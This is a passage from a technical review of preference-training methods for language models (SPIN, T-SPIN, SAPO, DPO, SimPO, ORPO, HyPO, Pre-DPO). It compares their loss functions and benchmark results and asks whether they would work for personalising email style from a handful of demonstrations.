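Yet DITTO beat SFT by about 12 points on its benchmark. One possible reason is that DITTO reuses its rejected samples for ten updates, and its replay pairs contain even older ones. For samples from an old checkpoint, the average gradient is no longer zero, and it pushes the policy away from that checkpoint. Repeated training on the same seven texts may also make the scaled margins too large for the approximation to hold.

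### T-SPIN: a comparison with the initial model

SPIN takes its rejected responses from the previous round's model, and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes training unstable. If a sampled response is identical to the demonstration, the margin is zero for every possible policy, so the loss stays at 0.69 and the pair provides no gradient.

Strictly, this argument applies only when the samples copy the demonstrations word for word. If the samples instead follow the same distribution as the demonstrations, the current policy still has the lowest expected loss, as Chen and colleagues proved for SPIN. But each pair still starts the round with a push of 0.5. These pushes cancel only on average, so with a finite dataset the policy may mostly fit noise.

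Their method, T-SPIN, adds a third response to each comparison. The initial model answers every prompt once, before training, and these answers stay in use throughout. In each round, the policy learns the ranking

demonstration > latest model's sample > initial model's sample

The second half of the ranking resembles DITTO's inter-model pairs, except that the older sample always comes from the initial model. Even if the latest samples become as good as the demonstrations, they should still differ from the initial ones, so this comparison keeps providing a signal.

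As in SPIN, the derivation starts with a scoring function f. Let y⁺ be the demonstration, y_t the latest model's sample and y_0 the initial model's sample. The scoring function should minimise the average of

−log σ( f(x, y⁺) − f(x, y_t) ) − w · log σ( f(x, y_t) − f(x, y_0) )

where w is the weight of the historical comparison. The next step is to find a policy whose responses score well. SPIN keeps this policy close to the previous one with a KL penalty, but T-SPIN rewards entropy instead:

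maximise: average of f(x, y) + τ · entropy of π

Entropy is the average of −log π(y | x). It is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. The same steps that solved the RLHF objective now give

π(y | x) = exp( f(x, y)/τ ) / Z(x)

This solution contains no reference model. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a distribution that makes every possible response equally likely, so T-SPIN in effect uses a uniform reference. Choosing f(x, y) = τ log π(y | x) makes the solution equal to π itself, as in SPIN, and gives the final loss:

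loss = −log σ( τ · [ log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y_t | x) ] ) − w · log σ( τ · [ log π(y_t | x) − log π(y_0 | x) ] )

The paper calls τ alpha and w beta. By default, τ is 1 and w is 0.1, so the historical comparison can influence training at most a tenth as strongly as the current one. In the first round w is 0, because the latest model is still the initial model.

The loss uses the same log-probabilities that determine what the model writes. Under SPIN, nearly half of the responses examined had a higher implicit reward but a lower log-probability than the response they were paired with.

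### How much did the extra comparison help?

Wang, Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B, a version of Mistral, on 50,000 examples from UltraChat200k. The model averaged 38.56 on ten benchmarks before training, and these scores afterwards:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
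| T-SPIN, no historical comparison | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |

SPIN peaked in the third round, while T-SPIN improved in every round. Removing the historical comparison lowered the average score by 3.1 points in the second round and 1.7 in the fifth. Almost half of the final difference came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a minimum length. The averages have no published error estimates, but the gap lasted for four rounds. This is better evidence for comparing a model's newer and older samples than DITTO's ablation, although it comes from a much larger dataset.

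T-SPIN also did well against SFT. After two rounds on 50,000 examples, it scored 42.56, compared with 40.65 for SFT on the same number of examples and 42.01 for SFT on about 200,000. On the original Mistral 7B, however, T-SPIN scored 43.32 after two rounds, below the 44.17 of SFT on the full dataset, and overtook SFT only in the fourth round.

Wang, Sun and colleagues present this as a solution for scarce data, but their smallest training set had 14,000 examples.

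A version of T-SPIN with a reference model did worse in every round than the version without one. But the reference was the previous round's model, so all the margins, including the historical one, returned to zero at the start of each new round. The experiment therefore provides no evidence against a fixed reference such as DITTO's.

The initial model was also easy to improve on. In one published example, it answered a request for a thank-you card with a list of questions about the organisation, while later versions wrote a proper letter. Assuming that later samples were better was therefore fairly safe. This assumption is riskier for DITTO, which starts from a chat model that can already write a competent email.

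### SAPO: a replay buffer and an averaged model

SPIN generates a full set of responses before each round, and they become outdated as the policy trains. *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (SAPO), by Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), alternates between generating a small batch of responses and training on a batch of pairs. It stores new pairs in a replay buffer that holds 2,000 pairs and discards the oldest when full. It samples each training batch at random from the buffer, giving more weight to the pairs it has used least.

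The rejected responses come from a moving average of the policy's weights, which should be less erratic than the policy itself. Every two training steps, SAPO updates this average:

new average = 0.5 · old average + 0.5 · policy

With these settings the average is only a few steps behind the policy, so most of the older material comes from the buffer.

SAPO also creates the rejected response by changing only part of the demonstration. It cuts out a segment of up to 256 tokens, has the averaged model rewrite it, and puts the new segment in its place. The two responses in a pair are therefore identical up to the rewritten segment and often share their endings.

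The experiments used 7,600 dialogues and went through them four times. With a DPO loss, SAPO averaged 65.2 on the Open LLM Leaderboard and SPIN 64.4 when both started from Llama 3 8B. With Mistral 7B, the scores were almost equal, at 64.7 and 64.6. The ablations used ORPO, a loss that needs no reference model:

| Version | Leaderboard | IFEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAPO | 67.4 | 50.4 | 7.45 |
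| Samples from the current policy | 66.0 | 36.7 | 7.49 |
| Whole responses instead of segments | 67.2 | 52.0 | 7.32 |

Using only current samples hurt instruction-following badly but had little effect on conversation. This partly agrees with DITTO, where replay helped, and alpha-SPIN, where sampling from two past models helped. Rewriting segments made much less difference.

Yin and colleagues also compared references for the DPO version. Llama scored 44.3 on IFEval with a fixed reference, 47.1 with a reference that periodically copied the policy, and 48.3 with one that copied the averaged model. So updating the reference can help even when training repeats examples, at least when each demonstration appears only about four times, far less often than in DITTO.

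### Should another model supply the responses?

A stronger model can write better preferred responses than the policy, and a group of models can provide more varied ones. But the policy's own responses show what it is likely to write and where it goes wrong. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have found advantages for both approaches, depending on the model and the task.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice…?*, trained three models on pairs from either source. The other models' responses came from UltraFeedback, a public collection, and the same small judge labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2:

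| Training pairs | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| One round, own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| One round, other models' | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Two rounds, other models' | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Other models', then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Llama gained three times as much from its own pairs as from other models' pairs, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own. Zephyr did best when it trained on other models' responses and then on its own. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and then benefits from high-quality examples close to its own output.

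A simpler explanation is that a weak model's best response is often not very good. In tests by Pan and colleagues, improving the preferred responses from low quality to the best available raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. Changing the quality of the rejected responses only moved the score between 33.6 and 36.5. Replacing 10% of a good dataset with pairs that included the model's own responses raised the score from 34.5 to 39.4. With worse preferred responses, the same change added only about two points.

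The better source of pairs also depends on the task. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, found that a Llama 3.1 model did better on mathematics and coding, by 5.7 and 7.0 points, when trained on pairs of its own outputs. Pairs from other models gave better results on creative writing and personal recommendations, by 2.9 and 3.3 points. The last two differences could be due to chance, because each category covers only part of an 805-prompt test.

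An equal mix of the model's own pairs and other models' pairs did best overall. A second Llama model scored 20.6 when trained on the mix, 15.2 on its own pairs and 14.2 on other models' pairs, with the same number of pairs each time. Variety alone doesn't explain this result. When Li and Khashabi made the Llama 3.1 model's own samples more random, the responses became more varied but worse, and the trained model's score fell slightly.

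Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) report in *CROCO* that training a model on its own responses has a clear advantage over training it on another model's. In their method, CroCo, a model writes 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts in several languages, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one, and the response whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the average becomes the rejected one. They trained EuroLLM 9B on its own responses and, in a separate run, on responses from Aya, a 3-billion-parameter model.

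Zhang, Basirat and Elliott describe the contrast as sharp, but when they trained on all seven languages together, the average gain was only about 0.4 points with EuroLLM's own pairs and 0.2 with Aya's. The largest difference came from training on Italian alone, where EuroLLM's own pairs raised the score by 3.6 points and Aya's lowered it by 0.5. Aya is also much smaller than EuroLLM, so the experiment does not separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a smaller one. They attribute the difference to the source of the responses rather than their quality, but they did not test a stronger outside model.

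### When the winner and loser come from different sources

In most of these experiments, both responses in a pair could come from the same source. DITTO mostly pairs a person's text with a model's, and such pairs have a particular weakness.

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen et al., 2025) compared several ways of building preference pairs from 10,000 prompts. In some, the preferred response was chosen by a person or written by GPT-4o, and the rejected one came from the model being trained. In another, the model wrote both responses and a reward model ranked them. The methods performed almost equally on general benchmarks. In safety training, models that learned only from their own responses were the hardest to trick into giving harmful answers, while those that learned from a stronger model's responses did worst.

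One possible reason is that the model could lower its loss by learning what GPT-4o's writing looks like, without learning when to refuse a dangerous request. When GPT-4o's responses were paired with the model's own, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. A simple linear classifier could also separate the two sets of responses easily.

Two other experiments also found little benefit from using another model's responses as the preferred ones. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found that training on pairs with a leading model's response as the preferred one and the policy's own as the rejected one did worse than using the policy's responses alone. The paper suggests that such pairs force the policy to reject some of its own responses that were better. This explanation is unconvincing because the experimenters had already removed pairs in which the leading model's response had a lower reward.

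*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) replaced only the preferred responses to the hardest prompts with those of a 70-billion-parameter model. One version scored 34.4 on AlpacaEval 2, the same as using the policy's own responses throughout, and the other scored 26.1.

For personal emails, much of what the model should learn is surface style, such as the person's slang and punctuation, so lowering its loss by adopting them is a success. The danger is that it will also learn the subject of the emails, as in the *Tenet* example.

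### What carries over to ten examples?

Of these experiments, only DITTO's ablations tested the source of responses with so few demonstrations. Some of the methods would also behave differently at such a small scale.

T-SPIN's historical comparison could encourage memorisation. If the policy reproduces one of the person's emails word for word, the comparison between the copy and the original has no gradient, so in SPIN that pair would not reinforce the copy. T-SPIN also includes a comparison in which the copy is preferred to the initial model's output, so training makes the copy more likely. Discarding samples that closely match a demonstration would reduce this risk, but it would not catch an email on a new subject that repeats only the person's joke.

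SAPO's buffer would keep every sample from a typical DITTO run, much as DITTO already does, because the run generates only 280 samples and the buffer can hold 2,000.

Rewriting segments looks more useful. Suppose SAPO keeps the first two sentences of the *Tenet* email and has the model rewrite the rest. Both versions are then about *Tenet*, so mentioning the film separates the preferred response from the rejected one less clearly, and the remaining differences are more likely to involve style. Most personal emails are shorter than 256 tokens, so the segments would have to be shorter too. Segment rewriting would be easy to test in DITTO, though SAPO's results give little reason to expect a large gain.

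Using another model's responses as the rejected ones is unlikely to help much, because training the policy to avoid phrases it never uses teaches it nothing useful. A stronger model's responses also can't easily replace the preferred ones, because that model doesn't write like the person either.

The safety results suggest another option, in which the policy writes both responses and the one closer to the person's style is preferred. POPri ranked a model's samples in a similar way, by how close they were to private documents. Using the policy's own samples would let the preferred text vary beyond the original seven, but it needs a reliable measure of style. The person could judge the samples instead, but the labelling experiment by Shaikh and colleagues suggests that matching DITTO this way would take more than 500 judgments.

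## Can the reference model be dropped or replaced by a better one?

DPO rewards a policy for improving on its reference model, but the policy uses only its own probabilities when it writes a response. A policy can therefore do well in training and still give the wrong response a higher probability. Some researchers remove the reference, as T-SPIN does, while others change how it enters the loss or find a better one.

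### A satisfied loss and a wrong ranking

Call log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) the policy's gap, and the same difference under the reference model the reference's gap. The DPO margin is the policy's gap minus the reference's gap. Suppose the reference strongly favours a stock reply over a person's own email, and both are forty tokens long:

| | Person's email | Stock reply | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
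| Reference | −80 | −35 | −45 |
| Policy | −45 | −40 | −5 |

The margin is −5 − (−45) = 40. With beta at 0.1, the loss and the push have both fallen to 0.018, so training on this pair has almost stopped. But the policy still makes the stock reply about 150 times as likely as the person's email.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. It can happen when the reference is pessimistic about a pair, meaning it gives the rejected response the higher probability. This is common, and even a Llama 3 8B model with prior preference training was pessimistic about roughly 45% of the pairs in UltraFeedback.

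A policy that ranks two texts wrongly can still write well. Suppose a policy gives each of ten stock replies a probability of 1%, and each of 10,000 emails in the person's style a probability of 0.009%. It writes in the person's style 90% of the time, although each stock reply is about 111 times as likely as any single email in that style.

A model that ranks preference pairs more accurately doesn't necessarily write better. When Liu and colleagues lowered beta from 0.01 to 0.005, their Mistral model ranked more held-out pairs correctly by its own probabilities (70.4%, up from 60.5%), but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell.

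### Taking the reference out

The simplest way to remove the mismatch is to delete the reference from the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β · policy's gap )

Liu and colleagues compared this loss with ordinary DPO on the same Mistral model and the same 64,000 pairs, using the best beta they found for each. They also tried a version whose reference is the SFT model's probability of the response without its prompt.

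| Loss | AlpacaEval 2 | Pairs ranked correctly | Length of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6 | 43.5% | 1.0 |
| DPO | 16.3 | 60.5% | 1.8 |
| No reference | 12.8 | 69.7% | 3.6 |
| Reference without the prompt | 13.6 | 60.2% | 1.9 |

The lengths are multiples of the original model's average. The model trained without a reference ranked the most pairs correctly but scored the lowest of the three trained models. Its responses were twice as long as the DPO model's. Liu and colleagues link the extra length to the more extreme probabilities this model gave to the token that ends a response.

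The best beta for the loss without a reference was 100, compared with 0.01 for DPO. As in T-SPIN, leaving out the reference amounts to rewarding entropy, and a larger beta strengthens the reward. Liu and colleagues think the higher entropy helped prevent degenerate output.

### SimPO: average probabilities and a target

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference and made two other changes. Their loss uses the average log-probability per token instead of the total, and it requires the preferred response to lead by a target amount γ:

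loss = −log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺ | x) / length of y⁺ − log π(y⁻ | x) / length of y⁻ ] − γ )

SimPO has no reference model to pull the policy back, so beta only sets the scale. SimPO's experiments usually used a beta between 2 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.3 and 1.6. In the example, the policy's average log-probability per token is −1.125 for the person's email and −1 for the stock reply. With beta at 2 and γ at 1, the push is 0.78, so SimPO would keep training hard on a pair that DPO had almost stopped training on.

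Dividing by length prevents one particular kind of drift. A long response has a low total log-probability simply because it has many tokens. If the preferred response is the longer one, a loss based on totals has to inflate the probability of long text to put it ahead. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length, their model wrote long, repetitive responses, and its AlpacaEval 2 score dropped well below DPO's:

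| Version | Mistral 7B after SFT | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with γ at 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without division by length | 11.9 | 19.1 |

These results agree with those of Liu and colleagues. Removing the reference model without changing anything else produces a worse model than DPO does, and most of SimPO's advantage depends on the length correction.

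SimPO's target margin, γ, does not limit how far the policy drifts. IPO penalises a policy for overshooting its target, but SimPO's loss keeps falling after the preferred response's lead over the rejected one passes γ. Raising γ made the model rank more held-out pairs correctly, but the quality of its output first rose and then fell. Raising γ also tended to make the preferred responses less likely.

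Meng and colleagues credit a low learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of large language models with keeping the policy close to its starting point. They also trained for only one pass over the data. The KL divergence stayed fairly small in their runs, but they acknowledge that a SimPO model could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates.

SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points in four settings, two with Mistral 7B and two with Llama 3 8B. Removing the reference model also cut training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10%. With Llama 3 8B Instruct and labels from a stronger reward model, SimPO led by 5.5 points after correction for length, but the two methods' uncorrected scores were equal.

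Both DPO and SimPO caused some forgetting. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct solved 68.7% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, but only 49.8% after DPO and 50.7% after SimPO. DPO's reference model therefore did not visibly protect a skill that the preference data hardly covered.

### ORPO: preference training inside SFT

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, start from a weakness of SFT. They trained a small model only on preferred responses and found that the rejected ones became more likely too, since both are dialogue of the same general kind. Their method keeps the SFT loss and adds a mild penalty on the rejected response:

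loss = SFT loss − λ · log σ( log[ odds(y⁺) / odds(y⁻) ] )

The odds of a response are P / (1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The weight λ was 0.1 for Mistral 7B, so the SFT term dominates.

The odds ratio pushes down the probability of rejected responses less than a ratio of probabilities would. Suppose the rejected response has a P of 0.4 and training aims for a log-ratio of 4, or a ratio of about 55. The ratio of probabilities cannot exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5, unless the rejected response's P falls, and it would have to fall below 0.02 for the ratio to reach 55. The odds ratio can reach 55 with the rejected response unchanged if the preferred response's P rises to about 0.97.

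ORPO's only restraint is therefore its tie to the preferred responses, since its loss doesn't refer to the starting model. The policy can't lower its loss by making both responses much less likely, as it can with DPO. But a P of 0.97 on a particular email means that the model can nearly recite it. The other examples in a large dataset make that hard to achieve, but seven emails would do little to prevent it.

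ORPO's samples for the same prompt were also more alike than DPO's. With Phi-2, their average similarity was 0.89 for ORPO and 0.80 for DPO, on a scale where 1 means identical. With Llama 2, the difference was only 0.01.

Hong and colleagues reported that Mistral 7B trained with ORPO narrowly beat Zephyr, a Mistral model trained with DPO. That result depended on Zephyr's beta of 0.1. Liu and colleagues report length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores of 13.4 for Zephyr, 14.7 for ORPO, and 16.3 for their own DPO model with a beta of 0.01. A new loss can easily look better than DPO if nobody has tuned DPO's beta.

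In an experiment by Meng and colleagues, adding an SFT term to SimPO made Llama 3 8B Instruct forget less mathematics, raising its GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1%. But its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 53.7 to 41.4.

### Using the reference only when it agrees

Yuan and colleagues keep the reference but ignore its gap when that gap is negative. Their method, HyPO, uses the loss

loss = −log σ( β · [ policy's gap − max(0, reference's gap) ] )

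In the example, HyPO changes the reference's gap from −45 to 0, which raises the push from 0.018 to 0.62. The push stays above 0.5 until the policy ranks the pair correctly. If the reference already favours the preferred response, HyPO is identical to DPO.

Their headline result is an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, but the models behind it also had a better reference, already trained with SimPO, and a fixed target of 10 added to the required gap. For Llama 3 8B after SFT, trained on about 61,000 pairs, the effect of the changed loss can be separated from these additions:

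| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 55.9% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.1 | 56.3% |
| HyPO, changed loss only | 28.8 | 60.4% |
| HyPO with both additions | 34.7 | – |

The changed loss accounts for 4.5 of the 10.4 points. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred its output to DPO's 55.9% of the time. The ablation doesn't include DPO with the same better reference and fixed target, so it can't show how much of the remaining gain depends on HyPO.

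Yuan and colleagues point out that noisy labels are a risk for HyPO. If a pair is mislabelled and the reference model correctly favours the better response, DPO soon gives the pair little weight, while HyPO keeps pushing the policy towards the worse response.

### Borrowing a stronger model

A reference doesn't have to be the model that training starts from. Liu and colleagues trained two SFT models against two stronger references, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which score 20.6 and 34.4 on AlpacaEval 2 themselves. The table gives the best score across several values of beta:

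| Model in training | Before | Own SFT model as reference | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.6 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

The strongest reference did not always help most. Each model did best with a reference from its own family (Tulu 2 is built on Llama 2), and Tulu 2 ended below its starting score when Mistral Instruct was the reference. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference must resemble the model being trained, though two models and two references are too few to show this is a rule. The reference doesn't need to divide text into the same tokens as the trained model, since Tulu 2 and Llama 3 use different vocabularies.

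The best beta was 1 with a well-matched, stronger reference, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when each model served as its own reference. A high beta keeps the policy close to the reference, which does less harm when the reference is already better than the policy.

The practical benefit may be small. Mistral 7B reached 20.3 with Mistral Instruct as its reference, but Mistral Instruct scores 20.6 by itself, so anyone able to run it could use it directly or train it further. In the experiments by Meng and colleagues, it reached 26.8 after ordinary DPO.

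A larger general model isn't obviously a better reference for one person's emails, because it doesn't write more like that person. The same small model with some of the person's other emails in its prompt might be better, although few-shot prompting worked poorly for Mistral 7B on the DITTO benchmark.

### Pre-DPO: training twice from the same start

*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the training data to make a better reference. It first trains the initial model with DPO or SimPO and uses the result as a "guiding reference". It then returns to the initial model and trains it with DPO on the same pairs, using the new reference. In TR-DPO, by contrast, the policy continues from its current weights when the reference is updated.

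The guide changes how much each pair counts. Instead of 0.5 for every pair, the initial push is

σ( β · [ guide's gap − initial model's gap ] )

Suppose the first run raised the gap by 20 on one pair and lowered it by 10 on another. With beta at 0.1, the second run starts with a push of 0.88 on the first pair and 0.27 on the second. It therefore gives more weight to pairs that the first run learned and less to those it failed to learn, which may have been mislabelled or in conflict with the rest.

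On AlpacaEval 2, the second run improved on the first in all eight comparisons:

| Initial model | DPO | Guided by DPO | SimPO | Guided by SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B after SFT | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B after SFT | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

The average gain is 2.5 points. Meng and colleagues put the sampling error of a single AlpacaEval 2 score at about 1 to 1.4 points, so several of these gains could individually be due to chance, but eight gains in the same direction are less likely to be.

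Extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. Two passes of ordinary DPO, which take as much training as one DPO run plus the guided run, scored 11.0 on the first Llama model and 35.2 on the second, while the guided runs scored 12.5 and 39.3. The best beta was also usually larger with a guide, which agrees with what Liu and colleagues found for stronger references.

Pan, Shen and colleagues also split UltraFeedback into two halves and trained a guide on each, using Qwen 2.5 3B:

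| Pairs used for the final run | DPO | Guide from the same half | Guide from the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 11.6 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Second half | 13.9 | 14.1 | 13.8 |

They conclude that a guide works best on pairs it has already seen. The second half hardly supports this, since all three scores are within 0.3 points of each other.

### Would any of this work with seven demonstrations?

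None of the experiments above used only tens or hundreds of pairs, and most used about 60,000. SAPO's experiments with ORPO used 7,600 dialogues, still about a thousand times as many as each author supplied in the DITTO benchmark.

The closest evidence is DITTO's ablation, in which replacing the reference model every round lowered performance by 24 points. DITTO's results are therefore sensitive to how the reference model is handled, but the ablation did not test removing it.

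With DITTO's pairs, HyPO would probably behave almost like a method without a reference. The rejected responses are mostly the model's own samples, which it gives high probability, while a person's email contains words the model would be unlikely to generate. The reference would therefore be pessimistic about most pairs, meaning that it would favor the rejected response, and HyPO ignores the reference on such pairs.

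SimPO and HyPO would also weaken the early stopping that a fixed reference provides. DPO's gradient can shrink while the demonstration is still less likely than a stock reply. This may waste information in a dataset of 60,000 pairs, but it helps prevent memorisation when there are only seven emails. A model can write in someone's style without making any one of their emails more likely than every stock reply.

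Pre-DPO has a different problem. A guide trained on all seven emails would have learned all of them well, so it could not separate useful pairs from misleading ones. If it had raised every gap by 60, every pair would start with a push of 0.95 at DITTO's beta of 0.05, and the second run would fit the same emails faster. A guide trained on four of the emails and applied to the other three would be more informative, because it could raise the gap only on pairs where something it had learned from the four also applied.

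Testing these predictions by running SimPO, ORPO and HyPO on ten authors should take less than a day. Each loss would need its own search over beta and the number of steps, because the comparison between Zephyr and ORPO shows how easily an untuned setting can change which method performs best. The search would need a separate set of authors.
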